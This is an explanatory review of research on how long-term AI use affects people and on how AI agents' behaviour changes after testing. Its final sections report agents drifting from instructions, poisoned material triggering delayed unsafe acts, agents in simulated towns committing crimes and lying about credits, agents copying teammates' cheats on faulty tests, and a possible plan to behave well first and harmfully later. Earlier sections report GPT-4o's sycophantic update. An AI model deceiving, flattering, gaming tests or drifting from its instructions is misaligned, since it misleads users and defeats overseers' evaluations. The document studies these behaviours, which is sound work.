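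The topic of conversation did make a small difference. People who discussed their feelings ended the month with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than that of people who discussed politics. But the feelings group was no worse off than people who had had only one conversation, so talking about feelings may have failed to help rather than caused harm.

The trial rules out a large effect on emotional health within a month. But a harm that builds up over a year could easily have been too small for it to detect after four weeks.

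### Three weeks of agreement

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to affirm what users say or believe, whether or not that is warranted. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, tested how it affects people's relationships. They randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to four groups. People in three of the groups had twelve conversations over three weeks with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the fourth group had none. The sycophantic version agreed with users and supported them. The neutral version presented several perspectives, and a second step removed any affirming language from its replies. The challenging version questioned users' reasoning.

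At the end, people with the sycophantic version were less satisfied with their real-world social contact than people with the neutral one, scoring 5.51 against 5.70 on a 7-point scale, or about 0.2 standard deviations lower. They did not spend less time with others. The researchers attribute the lower satisfaction to the chatbot raising the standard for feeling understood. People with the neutral version felt better understood by other people than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points, but with the sycophantic version the gap was only 0.13. A statistical analysis suggested that this narrower gap accounted for about 41% of the effect on satisfaction.

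The social satisfaction finding is plausible but needs repeating, because the measure was exploratory, although the team had registered it in advance. Three of the four main outcomes showed no significant difference between the sycophantic and neutral groups: how well people felt others understood them, their intellectual humility, and whether they rated themselves above average. The sycophantic version significantly reduced the fourth, people's usual preference for taking personal problems to friends and family, by 0.37 points on a 7-point scale. This shift appeared early and held steady, so it looks more like a quick effect that lasted than one that accumulated.

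The effect could be smaller or larger in ordinary use than in the trial. The researchers chose topics in which the user was considering something unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, because a sycophantic model can do the most damage there. Most chatbot conversations carry less of this risk. But the trial's chatbots forgot everything between conversations, and a model that remembers its users might make them feel better understood, which could make the effect larger.

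In a separate experiment, 500 people had a short conversation with each version, without labels, and chose the one they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic version was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it were more likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. A company that selected a version by user preference would probably have picked the sycophantic one, which left people less satisfied with their friends.

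### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which about 500 million people a week were then using through ChatGPT, and the new version agreed with users far too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

Part of the cause was the way OpenAI trained the model. In reinforcement learning, the model writes replies, a scoring system rates them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of replies more likely. OpenAI had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This and several other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

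OpenAI's tests did not catch the problem. The automated tests, including those of the model's behaviour, generally looked good. So did the A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version and OpenAI tracked their ratings, their choices between replies and how much they used it. Some of the experts who tried the model by hand said it felt "slightly off", but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, but the release process had no test for it. OpenAI released the update because users seemed to like it, and later said this was "the wrong call".

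The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI then watched early use and users' feedback, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about a day. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to block a release over such problems even when the A/B results look good. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

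Both accounts describe the model's behaviour but don't measure what happened to its users. The fault was also obvious enough for OpenAI to notice within days. If a model were only slightly more agreeable than the last one, staff and users might not notice for months.

The update and the two trials show that short-term approval can mislead a developer about long-term effects, but this is easy to overstate. In the UK trial, first impressions exaggerated the appeal of the warm models, but people still preferred those models after twenty sessions, so a developer who relied on first impressions would have made the same choice. Neither trial found that the version people preferred had damaged their mental health. However, the researchers could infer almost nothing about health from approval. People who used the warm models found them more engaging and felt better understood by them, but ended the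 month in the same emotional health as everyone else.

### Trials that found little

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned people to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. In the first version of the report, people who used the voices ended up slightly less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than people who typed. But that analysis adjusted for how long people chatted, and the voices made people chat longer, about six minutes a day instead of four. Adjusting for something the treatment changes can create a false difference or hide a real one. In the updated report, the assigned condition had no significant effect.

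People who chose to chat for longer were lonelier at the end, saw less of other people and depended more on the chatbot, even after the researchers allowed for their scores at the start. Although the trial was randomized, the researchers did not assign how long people chatted, so this part of it was observational. Someone who quarrels with a partner in the second week, for example, may become lonelier and also chat more, and the data would look the same.

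In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a commercial AI companion, or playing word games such as Wordle. The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or reported effects on relationships. The Replika group had a stronger wish for company and support after one and two weeks, but this difference was gone by the third week.

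Within the Replika group, people who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported bigger effects on their relationships, mostly good ones. Their scores on the social health questionnaire did not show the same pattern, so the reported effects may partly reflect how they thought about the chatbot. Only 155 people finished the trial, so it could reliably detect only effects of about 0.45 standard deviations or more. That is over twice the size of the effect that Ibrahim and colleagues found, so the two results are compatible.

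The choice of comparison matters as well as the number of people. Kirk and colleagues compared warm chatbots with cold ones, and Fang and colleagues compared different ways of using ChatGPT. Like Robert Kehoe's studies of lead workers, neither study had an unexposed group, so both would miss any harm that all chatbots cause. In the Fang trial, loneliness and time with other people both fell slightly over the month, but the researchers could not tell whether the chatbot or the season was responsible, because every participant used the chatbot.

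There is also evidence of benefits. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, reviews studies of AI companions, including his own. In one, talking to a companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to a human stranger. Each daily session over a week brought relief, but the effect did not accumulate. In a six-week study, college students who used a companion designed for wellbeing became less lonely than students who didn't, and felt more connected to their university. In another study, texting a randomly chosen person every day reduced loneliness more than texting a chatbot, although the two people had first met briefly face to face. AI companions probably can make people feel less lonely in the short run, but it is less clear what happens to someone who relies on that relief for years.

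### After the fourth week

None of these trials can show whether an effect will grow, level off or disappear. In the UK trial, the warm models' lead in engagingness shrank by about 0.36 points a session. If it had kept shrinking at that rate, the cold models would have overtaken them within three weeks of the trial's end. But people might equally have settled into a stable preference for warmth.

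The gap in social satisfaction is just as hard to extrapolate. If it grew steadily to 0.19 points over three weeks and continued at that rate, it would reach 3.3 points after a year, which is hard to believe on a 7-point scale. It might instead stay at 0.19 if it came from the first few conversations, or vanish if it came from the novelty of being agreed with. Ibrahim and colleagues call this an open question.

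The trials also involved much less use than some people choose. Kirk and colleagues asked participants for at most 50 minutes a week. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (Sahandi and Banks, 2026) analysed a survey of 467 people who talk to AI for social reasons. Respondents averaged about five and a half hours a week and had had their companions for an average of 19 months.

All four trials studied adults, but De Freitas cites a survey in which nearly three-quarters of American teenagers had tried an AI companion. A month-long trial of adults is a poor guide to what several years of use would do to a 14-year-old. De Freitas also describes an audit of five major companion platforms, all of which used emotional manipulation when people tried to leave, for example by making them feel guilty. The trials by Kirk and Ibrahim used research versions of the models, so they may have missed effects of commercial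 products that try to keep people talking.

### Users of AI companions over a year

Longer studies have to deal with the problem that loneliness and chatbot use can each cause the other. Time a lonely person spends with a companion chatbot may replace time with friends, or make friends seem less rewarding, and so increase the loneliness. Li and colleagues compare this with what media researchers call reinforcing spirals, in which people's interests affect what they choose to watch and read, which in turn changes their interests. Such spirals don't always escalate, because other parts of a person's life can interrupt them.

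A small made-up example shows why one survey cannot separate the two directions. Let *L* be a person's loneliness and *U* their chatbot use, measured every three months in standard deviations above their normal level:

Lₜ = 0.8Lₜ₋₁ + bUₜ₋₁

Uₜ = 0.8Uₜ₋₁ + 0.1Lₜ₋₁

The 0.8 means most of any change lasts until the next quarter, and the 0.1 means lonelier people go on to use the chatbot somewhat more. If the chatbot is harmless, *b* is zero. Suppose a close friend moves away and loneliness jumps by 1. A year later, with a harmless chatbot, loneliness is still 0.41 above normal and use is 0.20 above normal. With a harmful one (*b* = 0.1), the figures are 0.45 and 0.21. In both cases lonelier people use chatbots more, and a researcher who surveyed people only once would see almost no difference between the two.

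Repeated surveys are better because researchers can estimate *b* by checking whether people whose use has risen go on to become lonelier than their earlier loneliness would predict. Folk and Dunn (2026) did this in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* with more than 2,000 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia. They answered four surveys over a year, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*.

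The result depended on how the researchers measured loneliness. When they used a single question about emotional isolation, more social use of chatbots predicted more isolation later. When they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, feeling less connected predicted more chatbot use later, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a change in connection. A single question may pick up a change in mood that a broad measure misses, but it is noisier. PsyPost reports that the researchers described their analyses as exploratory and urged caution. Repeated surveys also don't remove confounding, for example by a period of depression.

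*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, September 2026) followed heavier users. It surveyed 1,182 people who used Character.AI, a platform where people talk to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who used the chatbots intensively at the start tended to still do so a year later, and they also tended to use them more for companionship and tell them more about themselves. Those who were more engaged at the second survey had lower wellbeing, even after controlling for their wellbeing a year earlier. They also spent less time with other people in person, which statistically explained much of the link between engagement and lower wellbeing.

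The study is consistent with the idea that companions displace friends but is far from proving it. Zhang and colleagues asked about time with other people only in the second survey, so they cannot tell whether chatting reduced time with friends or having fewer friends to see led people to chat more. The three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues found no change in time spent with others. Displacement may take longer than three weeks, or heavy users may be people who were already withdrawing.

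The estimated effects were also small. Engagement at the start did not directly predict wellbeing a year later, and the indirect link through continued use was 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations. Dropout was 63%, mostly because people had left the survey platform. Heavier users and people with higher wellbeing were less likely to return. Zhang and colleagues corrected for this statistically, but no correction can account for reasons for dropping out that they did not measure. They also could not tell whether Character.AI had changed its models during the year.

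Isolated users may fare worse than others. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes research from the same laboratory in which people with few social ties who sought emotional support from companions had lower wellbeing. In their trial, however, Ibrahim and colleagues found that the effects of sycophancy on their main outcomes were no larger for people with weaker social networks. Isolated people who seek out a companion may differ from those whom researchers assign to one, for instance by already being more distressed.

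Sahandi and Banks sorted their 467 users into five groups, from people who treated the AI as a tool to people who felt an intimate bond with it. The closer the bond, the more the AI met people's need to feel cared for and close to someone. But the groups differed only slightly in loneliness. A company that asked users whether their companion made them feel cared for could therefore get high scores from people who were still lonely.

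## Whether people lose skills after months of working with AI

Researchers can ask people whether they feel lonely, but people who are losing a skill at work may not notice, because the AI system they work with makes up for the loss. Suppose a doctor finds precancerous growths in 30 of every 100 patients without AI and in 36 with it. A year later, the doctor might find them in only 24 without AI but still in 36 with it, so the hospital's records would show no change. The hospital would discover the loss only by measuring how often the doctor finds growths with the AI turned off.

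Deskilling means losing an ability, usually through lack of practice. A trainee who has AI from the first day may never acquire the ability, which some medical researchers call "never-skilling". Researchers can detect deskilling by comparing people with their own earlier performance. Trainees have no earlier performance, so researchers have to compare them with people who trained without AI.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

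The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist inspects the bowel with a camera. AI tools mark possible growths on the screen. The usual measure of an endoscopist's work is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies that find at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancer). Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021. They looked only at the 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. The 19 endoscopists who performed them had an average of 28 years' experience. Their adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points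 (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Nobody randomised the comparison between the months before the AI was installed and the months after, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the drop. The centres were taking part in a randomised trial, but its randomisation applied only after installation, when the date of the examination decided whether the AI was on.

The patients changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more people from their waiting lists. They did 795 diagnostic colonoscopies in the earlier period and 1,382 in the later one, including those done with AI and those done without it. The later patients were slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which should raise it. Adjusting for age and sex made almost no difference to the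 result, but Zhou (2025) argues in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that the groups probably still differed in other ways.

Zhou also points out that the study has no data on withdrawal time, which is how long the doctor spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the camera out. Doctors who hurry find less, so without this data nobody can tell whether the endoscopists had become worse at spotting adenomas or had just sped up.

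The secondary outcomes give less reason to doubt a real loss of skill than Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*. Another objection, which they raise, is that these outcomes did not clearly fall. The average number of adenomas per colonoscopy fell 20%, from 0.54 to 0.43, about the same proportion as the detection rate, but the fall missed statistical significance because the counts vary more. Advanced adenomas stayed at about 0.06 per colonoscopy, but they were so rare that the study could have missed a change of nearly half in either direction.

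The differences between doctors are a better reason for doubt. The detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women, but only from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, a drop that could easily be chance. The two centres with the highest rates at the start also had the largest falls. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

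With the AI on, the endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of patients. A hospital that compared its AI days with its other days would conclude that AI had raised detection by about three points, although both rates were lower than before AI arrived. Robert Kehoe's lead research had the same kind of problem, because his controls were also contaminated with lead. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whom AI had already made worse. But the three detection rates would also fit if the later patients had fewer adenomas and the AI helped a little.

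The journal later printed several letters about the study, including one with the same title by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025). In their reply, Budzyń and two co-authors called the work "hypothesis-generating" and said the field needs trials to determine whether the effect is real. In the original paper, they had argued that such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in a few months for unrelated reasons. That is reasonable, but it would also be surprising if three months of part-time AI use eroded a skill built over 28 years. If the effect is real, it is more likely a lapse of attention than forgetting. Budzyń and colleagues also tend to favor this explanation, and cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when they had AI.

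### Later studies in Japan and Norway

Two larger studies found no decline. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) followed endoscopists at a single Japanese centre for three years, with AI in half of the examination rooms. They analysed 4,712 colonoscopies, matched so that patients examined with and without AI were similar. In the rooms without AI, doctors who had started with high detection rates kept improving and the others stayed about the same.

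Three years is long enough for a slow loss of skill to appear, but also for doctors to improve for other reasons, which could hide the loss. The patient groups were also imperfectly matched. Doctors found 31 invasive cancers in the group without AI and 16 in the group with it, a difference that *Reply to Henry and East* attributes mainly to unmeasured differences between the patients.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a direct test. Thirteen Norwegian endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The study measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

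| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group differed significantly between the beginning and the end of the study. By the usual formula, the study had roughly a 90% chance of detecting a fall among the experienced doctors as large as the Polish one, so this is decent evidence against a big lasting loss. It is weaker evidence about the others, who were still learning and might have improved more if they had never had AI. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

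The Norwegian and Polish results may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill may be temporary and disappear some time after doctors stop using AI. Or perhaps the experienced Norwegian doctors never relied on AI enough to lose skill, since it did not help them find more polyps.

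### A year of AI in radiation oncology

Radiation oncologists treat cancer with beams that have to kill the tumour and spare the tissue around it. Specialists called dosimetrists plan each patient's treatment. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) reports a year-long study of a North American hospital system that had just begun to use AI to draft these plans. The 42 participants were doctors, physicists, dosimetrists and administrators. The researchers held 24 interviews, five workshops and 52 sessions in which they watched participants think aloud as they worked.

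By the hospital's own measures, the AI was a success, with planning 15% faster and the plans slightly better. But after a few months some staff became uneasy. One senior doctor said, "My intuition is rusting." He used to sense at once when something was wrong with a complex plan, but said he now did so less often. Around the sixth month the complaints became more specific, and by the ninth, at least three dosimetrists said they had become slower at planning by hand.

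Interviews are good for finding out what to measure. The researchers watched a dosimetrist who used to draw up three or four plans by hand and now often stopped at one or two. She told them that the AI's plan was decent and it was tempting to accept it. Trying fewer alternatives is a plausible way to lose a skill. A hospital that tracks speed and plan quality would otherwise have no reason to count them, but after an interview like this it could check for the same change in other staff.

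Interviews cannot show how much skill people lost or whether AI was the reason. Nobody had tested the participants before they began using AI, and there was no comparison group. People also judge their own abilities poorly and influence each other. When one doctor in a workshop warned about losing their instincts, others began to recall near-misses they had never linked to losing skill. They may have recognized a real link for the first time, or fitted old memories to a new idea.

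The researchers asked a couple of dosimetrists to make a plan without AI. It took them longer than it used to, but the exercise was informal and the paper gives no times from before or after. During the year, the team also added a feature that showed why colleagues had made particular decisions, partly to discourage over-reliance, so the participants weren't working with the original tool alone. Ehsan and colleagues write that the participants' accounts confirmed their hypothesis. That claim is too strong, because the accounts make deskilling more believable but don't measure it.

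### Fifteen minutes of help

Randomised experiments can show that AI caused a change, but so far they have been very short. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, recruited 1,222 people for three experiments of about 15 minutes each. In the first, everyone worked on 12 fraction problems, some with OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar, already loaded with the answers. Then the AI disappeared without warning and everyone did three more problems alone. They could skip any problem, and there was no penalty for a wrong answer.

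The table shows how people did on the last three problems.

| Experiment | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% (difference not significant) |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment's exclusion rule probably inflated its result. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with AI could solve three by copying its answers. The rule removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it, so more weak students stayed in the AI group. The second experiment excluded people based on a test given before the AI was available, and the gap shrank from 17 points to 6, which is the better estimate for fractions.

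In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mostly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for people who had asked for hints or clarification. This suggests that how people use AI matters, but participants chose how to use it, and those who wanted answers may have cared less about the task.

Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, found something similar with logic puzzles. In their study, 124 people solved puzzles alone, then for 20 minutes with or without AI on request, then alone again. People who had used AI did about 6% worse at the end than their scores in the middle phase predicted, and people who had not used it did slightly better than predicted. An employer who judged workers by what they do with AI would likewise overestimate what they can do alone. The effect of making AI available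 was less certain. People with cheap access to AI improved less than people with none, but the difference was not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

Fifteen minutes is probably too short for anyone to forget how to add fractions. The people with AI had less practice, and they may have been annoyed at having to work alone again. These experiments therefore come closer to testing never-skilling than deskilling.

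Whether such a short effect predicts a long one depends on which of these explanations is right. Annoyance might pass within the hour, but missed practice could add up if a student hands over every exercise for a year. Liu and colleagues also suggest that quick answers make unaided work feel slower and harder, which leads people to ask for more help. They did not test this self-reinforcing process. They tested people immediately after the AI became unavailable, so they don't know whether the effect would have lasted until the next day.

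Some longer-term evidence comes from schools. Liu and colleagues cite a trial in which high-school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 later did worse without it, and a version designed to work more like a tutor reduced the harm. The experiments provide very little evidence about experienced workers, who have already practised their skills.

Longer studies of general problem-solving are scarce and often weak. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed students and staff at a German institute three times over six months. The share who used AI daily rose from 52% to 96%. But each survey had only 21 to 36 people, some of them new each time, and the study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether anybody's skills changed.

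### When losing a skill may not matter

A person who has lost some skill may still do better with AI than they ever did alone. For example, a doctor might find growths in 30 of 100 patients before using AI, and later in 36 with it and 24 without it. Patients as a whole would be worse off than before only if the AI were switched off more than half of the time.

It is unclear whether real doctors gain this much. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which endoscopists found adenomas in 44.7% of patients with AI and 36.7% without. A three-month trial at Zhou's own hospital found no benefit, and the unit stopped using the system. In the Polish study, adenoma detection was higher with AI than without it in the same months, but no higher than before AI arrived, and there were too few cancers to compare. One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre therefore misread the paper as showing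 that AI still finds more cancers overall.

People also stop needing some skills. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved students' mathematical skills. They think it is an open question whether AI will be different, since a calculator takes over the arithmetic while AI can take over the reasoning as well. Liu and colleagues respond to this kind of argument by saying that people may need even a skill a machine can perform in order to learn the next one, as they need fractions to learn algebra.

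Van de Sande and colleagues prefer the term "skill reallocation". An endoscopist who no longer has to scan every frame for growths can concentrate on exposing the whole surface of the bowel and deciding what to do about each growth. They argue that this shift becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is missing, faulty or misleading.

To catch an AI's mistakes, a doctor has to see what it missed, which takes much the same skill as working without it. Pilots are the usual precedent. According to Margondai and colleagues, research on cockpit automation found that pilots mostly kept their manual skills but got worse at keeping track of the situation and diagnosing failures. Budzyń and colleagues cite another study in which manual flying also got worse. If AI at work has the same effect, people will lose some of the skills they need most when the AI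 fails.

### Measuring people without the AI

The most direct way to detect skill loss is to measure people's unaided performance before they start using AI and at regular intervals afterwards. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals audit work done with AI separately from work done without it, and schedule regular practice with the AI switched off. Some staff in the radiation study had already started this kind of practice. One made at least one plan a week by hand, and another ran a weekly bet in which colleagues tried to predict the AI's plan and the closest guess won a coffee.

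Arranging for people to practise without AI is easier than measuring whether their skills have declined. A hospital would need about 820 unaided colonoscopies from before AI is introduced and another 820 from after to reliably detect a fall in the detection rate from 28.4% to 22.4%. The Polish endoscopists averaged about 40 each in either period. A hospital might therefore be able to measure its endoscopists as a group, but it would need many years to find out whether one of them was getting worse.

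The measurement might also harm some patients. If AI adds eight percentage points to detection, as the trials suggest, then after 820 colonoscopies without it, about 65 people would still have adenomas that the doctor would have found with AI. The measurement wouldn't harm patients where AI adds nothing to detection, as at Zhou's hospital.

Testing people on recorded cases would avoid most of these problems. Endoscopists could look for growths in videos where experts have already identified them, and dosimetrists could plan old cases by hand within a time limit. Everyone would face the same cases, so a change in the patients could not be mistaken for a change in skill, and no patient would go without AI. But people try harder when they know they are being tested. If the Polish doctors had become less attentive rather than less able, they might have passed, so a hospital would still need to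 check some routine work.

The timing of a test also affects what it measures. Testing people on a day without AI, when they use it the rest of the week, shows what would happen if the AI suddenly failed, while testing them some months after they stop using it shows whether the skill comes back.

Testing and manual practice take time away from other work. When a physicist in the radiation study asked for regular manual practice, an administrator answered, "Good luck selling that when we're 15% faster." The tests are also most useful to a hospital that has scores from before it adopted AI. To assess trainees who have always had AI, the hospital needs scores from people who trained without it, and there will be fewer of those people to test each year.

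## AI agents whose behaviour changes after the test has ended

The doctors and students in the last section changed while they used AI. An AI agent's behaviour can also change, even if nobody retrains it, so a test that was accurate in March may poorly predict what the same agent does in June.

An agent's behaviour can change after a test in two ways. The agent may drift, as its memory, the material it reads and the other agents it works with gradually alter what it does, without anyone planning the change. Or it may pursue one goal all along, following a plan in which it behaves well early on and takes harmful steps later. A long enough test should usually reveal drift but might never reveal such a plan, and making agents less prone to drift could make a harmful plan more likely to succeed.

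### How an agent carries an early error forward

A language model has no memory between steps. At each step, the software around it sends the model its instructions, a record of what it has done so far and any notes it has saved, and the model replies with the next action. On a long job, the record becomes too long for the model to take in, so the software has to shorten it, often by having a model summarise it.

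Suppose a company tells an agent never to refund more than $500 without asking a manager. On Tuesday a manager approves a refund of $800. The agent's working summary on Wednesday lists $800 refunds as approved, so the agent pays a few more without asking. By Friday its record contains a dozen large refunds that nobody objected to, and the next one looks normal. An evaluator who read only Friday's record and decision might see nothing wrong.

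If an instruction survives each hand-over with probability *s*, it survives *n* hand-overs with probability *sⁿ*. If *s* is 99.9%, the instruction survives 1,000 hand-overs only about 37% of the time. But it survives 20 hand-overs 98% of the time, so a tester who watched 20 would probably see no losses. By the rule of three, the tester would need to see about 3,000 hand-overs without a loss to be confident that the loss rate was below one in 1,000.

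This calculation assumes that a lost instruction never comes back. Many systems resend the original instructions at every step, which prevents that kind of loss. The agent then has the right instructions in its context, but also a long record of behaviour that may contradict them.

### Taking over from an agent that has drifted

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, tested what models do with such a record. Each model ran an imaginary hedge fund and was told to maximise profit, but it also received news and messages in favour of buying shares in low-emission companies instead. The drift score was in effect the share of the fund's money in the wrong stocks. Over 30 steps, GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, drifted, while the newer models' scores stayed at roughly zero.

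After those 30 steps, the team had the newer models take over GPT-4o-mini's fund, along with the record of what it had done. Their instructions were still to maximise profit. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash kept moving money in the wrong direction. Models that reason before acting did better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently corrected the problem. A company that had tested Qwen3 from a clean start would have found no drift, and could then have used it to continue a job that an older model had begun.

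Some of this "goal drift" looks more like inertia than a change of goal. In another experiment, the goal changed from low emissions to profit partway through, and most models that took over later invested new money correctly but didn't sell the old shares. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the instructions covered the whole budget. Clearer instructions helped some models, especially GPT-5-mini. The fund experiments had only ten runs each, and the takeovers in the first one all started from the same GPT-4o-mini record. In a simulated emergency room, the influence of an inherited record depended heavily on the setting.

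Harm can also come long after its cause. In *OpenART Arena*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) deliberately altered material that agents relied on during long tasks. The first unsafe act came a median of 37 actions after the agent read the altered material, and in the middle half of cases the gap was 20 to 66 actions. The team also examined six older safety tests, which typically lasted between one and 15 actions, so most would have ended too early to detect such a failure. But the team was searching for attacks that worked, in tasks that typically took 97 actions. The median of 37 therefore shows how late a failure can come, but it doesn't measure how often failures happen in ordinary use.

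Other figures on drift are projections from simulations rather than measurements. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) uses 847 simulated workflows to project a median of 73 interactions before drift becomes detectable, and a fall in task success from 87% to 51% once it is severe. These figures depend on the simulation's assumptions, and the very small p-values don't make them more reliable, because simulating more workflows can shrink a p-value. Rath's method of comparing an agent's later conduct with its first 20 interactions could still be useful if someone has checked that the agent behaved well in those 20.

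### Fifteen days in five simulated towns

The longest test of drift covered here, *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), ran ten agents for 15 days in a simulated town with a town hall, a library and a police station. The agents kept diaries, remembered past events and labelled each other as friends or rivals. They died if they ran out of energy or if the others voted to remove them. Any agent at the town hall could propose a law, which passed with 70% of the vote. The rules forbade theft, violence and arson, but the software allowed agents to commit them.

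The team ran five towns with the same roles, rules and starting conditions. Only the underlying model differed.

| Model | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | None | 58 proposals, 98% of votes in favour |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Rose steadily for all 15 days | Moderately active |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 (all dead within four days) | Rose fast until the collapse | A few proposals |
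| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Few | No votes |
| All four models mixed | 3 | 237, rising fast and then levelling off | The most active, but close to deadlock |

Akkil and colleagues found that the towns had visibly diverged within the first week, and they think a group's first few days may be enough to forecast how it will end up. This is encouraging but falls well short of a forecast, because the team already knew how each town had ended when it looked back at the first week, and one town had died out within that week. Crime in the mixed town would also have misled a forecaster, because it rose quickly and then flattened. The team suggests that the agents may have begun to restrain each other, but the deaths of seven of the ten agents may also have played a part.

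The study's biggest weakness is its small number of runs. The team ran each town several times and reports that the overall pattern held, but the published figures come from one representative run of each. Because the ten agents in each town talk to each other all day, their behaviour is not independent, and the study is closer to five observations than to fifty. The team also chose cheaper models to save money. All the authors work for Emergence AI, which built the platform and has an interest in showing that short tests miss things. The paper also describes the 15 days as real time in one place and simulated time in another.

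The results are better evidence that models differ than that their behaviour changes. The Claude town had no crime at the start or the end. The relevant comparison for change is between the mixed town and the others. Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6% of their actions in their own town but only 0.4% in the mixed town. Claude agents committed no crimes in their own town and three in 8,168 actions in the mixed town. Three crimes, all by one agent, are weak evidence that living with other models made Claude agents behave worse. Even agents running the same model in the same town could behave very differently. One Gemini agent broke the rules in 7.8% of its actions and another in 0.6%.

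The results also depended on what the team chose to count. The Claude town had no crime, but it had 18 confirmed cases of deception, the most of any town. In nearly all of them, an agent begged others for credits by claiming to have none when it still had some in its account.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Other agents can change an agent's behaviour much faster than this. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one of the automatic tests was faulty, so correct code failed it. An agent could submit correct code anyway, report the fault, or cheat by writing code specifically to pass the faulty test, which the instructions forbade. Vaid used 20,111 agents across 17 experiments.

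When agents running one OpenAI model worked alone, 7% cheated. When they could open a shared file and see that a teammate's cheat had passed, 94% cheated. When the file contained only honest work, 4% did. The model and the rule against cheating were the same each time, so a pre-deployment test of the agent alone would have accurately measured how often it cheated alone but been almost useless for predicting its behaviour after it saw a teammate's cheat pass.

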